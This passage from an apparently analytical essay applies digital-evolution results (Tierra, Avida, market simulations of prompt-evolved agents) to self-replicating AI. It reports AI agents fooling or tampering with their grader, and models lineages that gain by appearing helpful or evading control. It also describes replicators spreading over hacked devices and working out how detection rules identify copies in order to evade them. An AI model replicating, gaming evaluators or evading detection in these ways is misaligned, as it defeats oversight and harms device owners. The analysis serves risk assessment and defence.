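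In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that breeders will see only behaviour, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Boudry rejects a general rule of precaution because it ignores what people lose by going without a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power as an example.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry holds that a language model only appears to deceive, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but it would not apply to an AI replicator whose copies survive only if they go unnoticed. A system can also defeat a test without having evolved in the wild. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, which Lo and Zhao discuss in a paper introduced below, roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

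Both sides want to prevent uncontrolled replication. Müller and colleagues call for complete central control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close such agents are and how bad the outcome would be. Rana and Singh add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

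### What changes when variation is not blind

Mutations in Tierra and Avida are random, and organisms inherit little besides code. AI replicators could choose their changes, pass on what they had learned, and borrow software. Müller and colleagues compare this borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages, according to The Brighter Side of News. Owners and security teams would also respond to the replicators.

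Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much faster a population adapts when it can learn and search. In their model, each member of a population picks one of two actions in every generation, and conditions shared by everyone decide which action leaves offspring. If each action used to succeed half the time and the first now succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80 per cent of its members choose the first action. If all of them choose it, the lineage dies out as soon as the other action succeeds instead.

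At first, only a small lineage behaves in the best way, and everyone else still splits evenly. Their formulas then give roughly these results:

| How the population adapts | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Selection only, with the better lineage at one in a million | About 72 generations until it is common |
| Selection only, with the better lineage at one in a thousand | About 36 generations until it is common |
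| Everyone else learns a tenth of the remaining difference per generation, and offspring inherit it | 22 generations to make up nine tenths of the difference |
| The same, but each generation also tries ten variants and keeps the best | About one generation to make up nine tenths |

In the last row, each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, from none to all of it. Learning and search remove the wait for a rare good type to multiply, which was the slow part of many Avida runs.

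The model's assumptions favour search, because every variant moves in the right direction and an outside evaluator reliably picks the best. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that measures the wrong thing. The population then moves towards the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only speeds this up.

With these differences in mind, five inferences from digital evolution can each be tested against what is known about AI.

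### Cheaper copies win

Tierra's programs lost nearly three quarters of their length when the slicer favoured small size. An experiment with language models has produced a similar result. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of 20 AI agents that solved arithmetic problems for money. The agents all used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

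Each agent started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, and the researchers used the resulting offspring as the replacement. Agents never learned the payment rule or their own results, so they could not adjust on purpose. In a third set of populations, agents had no money, and the researchers removed two at random each round.

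| Rule | Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 100 per answer, lose 500 if it is wrong | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Earn 100 per answer, lose 1 per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No money, random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Under the second rule, the average starting agent lost 209 units per round and was bankrupt by round 5. By round 25, the average loss had fallen to 60 units. Charging for tokens also removed the accuracy, even though nobody had penalised correct answers, because agents that use more tokens tend to get more sums right.

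This result complicates the domestication argument, because people set the prices and the population still acquired a trait that no customer would want. Boudry could reply that a customer who checked the answers would have prevented this trait, as the first rule did. So breeding through a market works only for traits that somebody measures and pays for.

The inference is weaker where a larger replicator can gain more resources than its extra size uses. Avida's organisms grew longer because computations brought in more processor time than they used, and an AI replicator that earned enough to pay for its own computing would be in the same position. Inherited knowledge might also be useful enough to justify the extra resources needed to copy it. Designed variation can also make replicators larger. With random removal, the agents tended to use more tokens and become more accurate, which suggests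 that the model rewriting the prompts tended to make them more thorough, although the change was not statistically significant.

Borrowing makes small copies more attractive. A replicator that downloads its weights from a public site when it arrives, a case Zhou and Freeman consider, only has to send a small program.

Defenders could reverse the ranking. Suppose each copy of one type makes a new copy every three days and lasts four days on average, while each copy of a quieter type makes one every eight days and lasts 40. For every existing copy, the first type gains 0.33 copies a day and loses 0.25, while the second gains 0.125 and loses 0.025. The slower-copying type therefore grows faster, with a net gain of 0.10 copies a day compared with 0.08.

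### Freeloaders appear where machinery is shared

Tierra's parasites needed access to a neighbour's code and something to gain by using it. AI replicators could meet the first condition by sharing hacked machines, accounts or copies of a model. They are less certain to meet the second, because running a model takes memory and processor time no matter who supplied the file. Borrowing another replicator's weights therefore saves only the transfer. Using the other replicator's machines or money would save much more, and would resemble the energy theft in Jha and colleagues' soup.

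Accidents would produce few such freeloaders among AI replicators, because exact copying prevents the mutations that create them. Stringmol's new parasites came from mutated hosts. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* explains that they could get past defences because they had lost part of their code but kept the features by which replicators recognise their own kind. A replicator that can write code could instead design a parasite. Hosts with the same ability could lock their machines against other replicators as soon as they noticed the theft.

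In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a different shared resource, human help. Each AI copy either spends part of its resources on serving people or puts everything into reproducing. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can stop all of them at once. People then try to restore only the helpful copies but make mistakes.

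Suppose that such a failure strikes in 2 per cent of training cycles, and that serving people takes a tenth of a copy's resources. With no other rewards, the fastest-growing lineage contains this share of helpful copies:

| How often people judge a copy correctly | The lineage's own ability to recover, compared with human help | Share of helpful copies |
|---|---|---|
| Always | None | 20% |
| 95% of the time | None | 15% |
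| 85% of the time | None | 0% |
| Always | One tenth | 10% |
| Always | One quarter | 0% |

In this model the freeloaders are the unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake. A lineage is protected by help that people give only to helpful copies. Being useful to humanity in general does not protect it, because its rivals share that benefit. Lo and Zhao also find that severe penalties can backfire when people judge imperfectly, because a lineage can then gain more by looking helpful or evading control than by being helpful.

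The model fits AI systems that companies run and repair much better than it fits replicators on hacked household devices. The owners of those devices would not willingly restore any of the copies, so the replicators would have no incentive to serve people from the start.

### Dominant types succeed one another

In Tierra's size-neutral runs, large organisms displaced small ones within a few generations. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes the same pattern as normal in Avida, where the fittest type takes over until another replaces it. Pilgrim and colleagues also saw a takeover among their agents. Where agents paid for tokens, the leading founder's descendants made up 93 per cent of the final population on average, and in eight of the ten runs no other founder's descendants survived. Where agents were removed at random, the leading founder's share averaged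 32 per cent.

Turnover was almost the same in both cases, at about two agents per round, so it does not explain the difference. But the design caused part of the takeover, since only the five most profitable agents could become parents. A population of 20 is also small enough for one family to take over quickly.

Borrowing and inherited learning both make it less necessary for one lineage to replace another. In Tierra, a type that fell behind could only die out, but an AI replicator could copy its rival's improvement and survive. In Lo and Zhao's calculations, the leader's advantage shrinks as the lagging lineage learns, and the whole population can reach the best behaviour while both lineages survive. Useful software could then spread through a population without any one lineage taking over, so a count of lineages would understate how much had changed.

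Deliberate design should produce improvements more often than random mutation, so succession might be faster than in Tierra, where Standish found a gap of about two billion cycles without a new kind of organism. Defenders who target the most common type would also tend to cut successions short, and predators that did this in Tierra kept several prey types alive. A general security fix removes every type that relied on the same weakness, whether common or rare.

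### Scarce and varied resources keep several types alive

Avida supported three or four species when nine resources flowed in at a moderate rate. The corresponding resources for AI replicators would be different kinds of machine. Small models fit on more machines and large ones are more capable, so small replicators on household devices might persist alongside large ones on rented graphics chips.

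The analogy holds only if AI replicators face the same trade-off as Avida's organisms, which specialised because the code for each extra task used processor time. A type that could do every task without using extra time would have crowded out the rest. Language models do many jobs with the same weights, and a replicator could also carry instructions for fetching whichever model suited the machine it had reached. A single lineage would then occupy every niche. Avida's results don't rule this out, because its organisms could not swap their genomes on arrival.

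Variety may appear within a lineage rather than as separate species. In both of Lo and Zhao's models, members of the fastest-growing lineage often behave differently from one another, because a mixture survives conditions that would wipe out a uniform type. People looking for separate species of AI replicator could therefore miss most of the diversity.

Learning would blur the niches further, because a specialist that acquired a second skill could pass it on immediately. Defenders can also remove a niche. If manufacturers fix the flaw that lets replicators into one kind of television box, a type that lives only there disappears, while a type with several kinds of host shrinks and then recovers. AI replicators would therefore probably include fewer specialists than Avida suggests. No experiment has yet tested this with AI systems.

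### Exact copying slows evolution

Core War's copiers, computer viruses and Hintze's frozen populations all lacked new heritable differences, and Clune and colleagues found in contests that selection can favour error-free copying. An AI replicator that copied its weight file exactly would seem unable to evolve.

But a copy can inherit more than the weights. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents all ran the same unchanging model, but their behaviour diverged sharply within 25 rounds because they inherited different prompts. An AI replicator could also pass on notes, tools and edited weights, and it could add borrowed software to any of these without making a single copying error. Measuring copy fidelity on the weight file would give almost no information about how fast such a lineage was changing.

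A lineage could still stop producing variants, as Hintze's models did when a mutation switched off their variation. In Lo and Zhao's model, the best number of variants to try rises as trying them takes fewer resources. But they assume that no variant is harmful, and harmful variants were the reason that error-free lineages won in Avida. A replicator that tested each change before passing it on would avoid most of this damage, but it would use resources to run the tests. Whether selection would favour such testing depends on how often it found an improvement, which nobody has measured for AI replicators.

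Defenders benefit most when replicators copy themselves exactly, because one detection rule or security fix then works against every copy. Once a rule is in use, a copy that differs has an advantage, so a defence that misses some copies favours lineages that vary. Ofria's organisms got past his test by random mutation, but a replicator that could work out how a detection rule identifies copies would not have to wait for a mutation.
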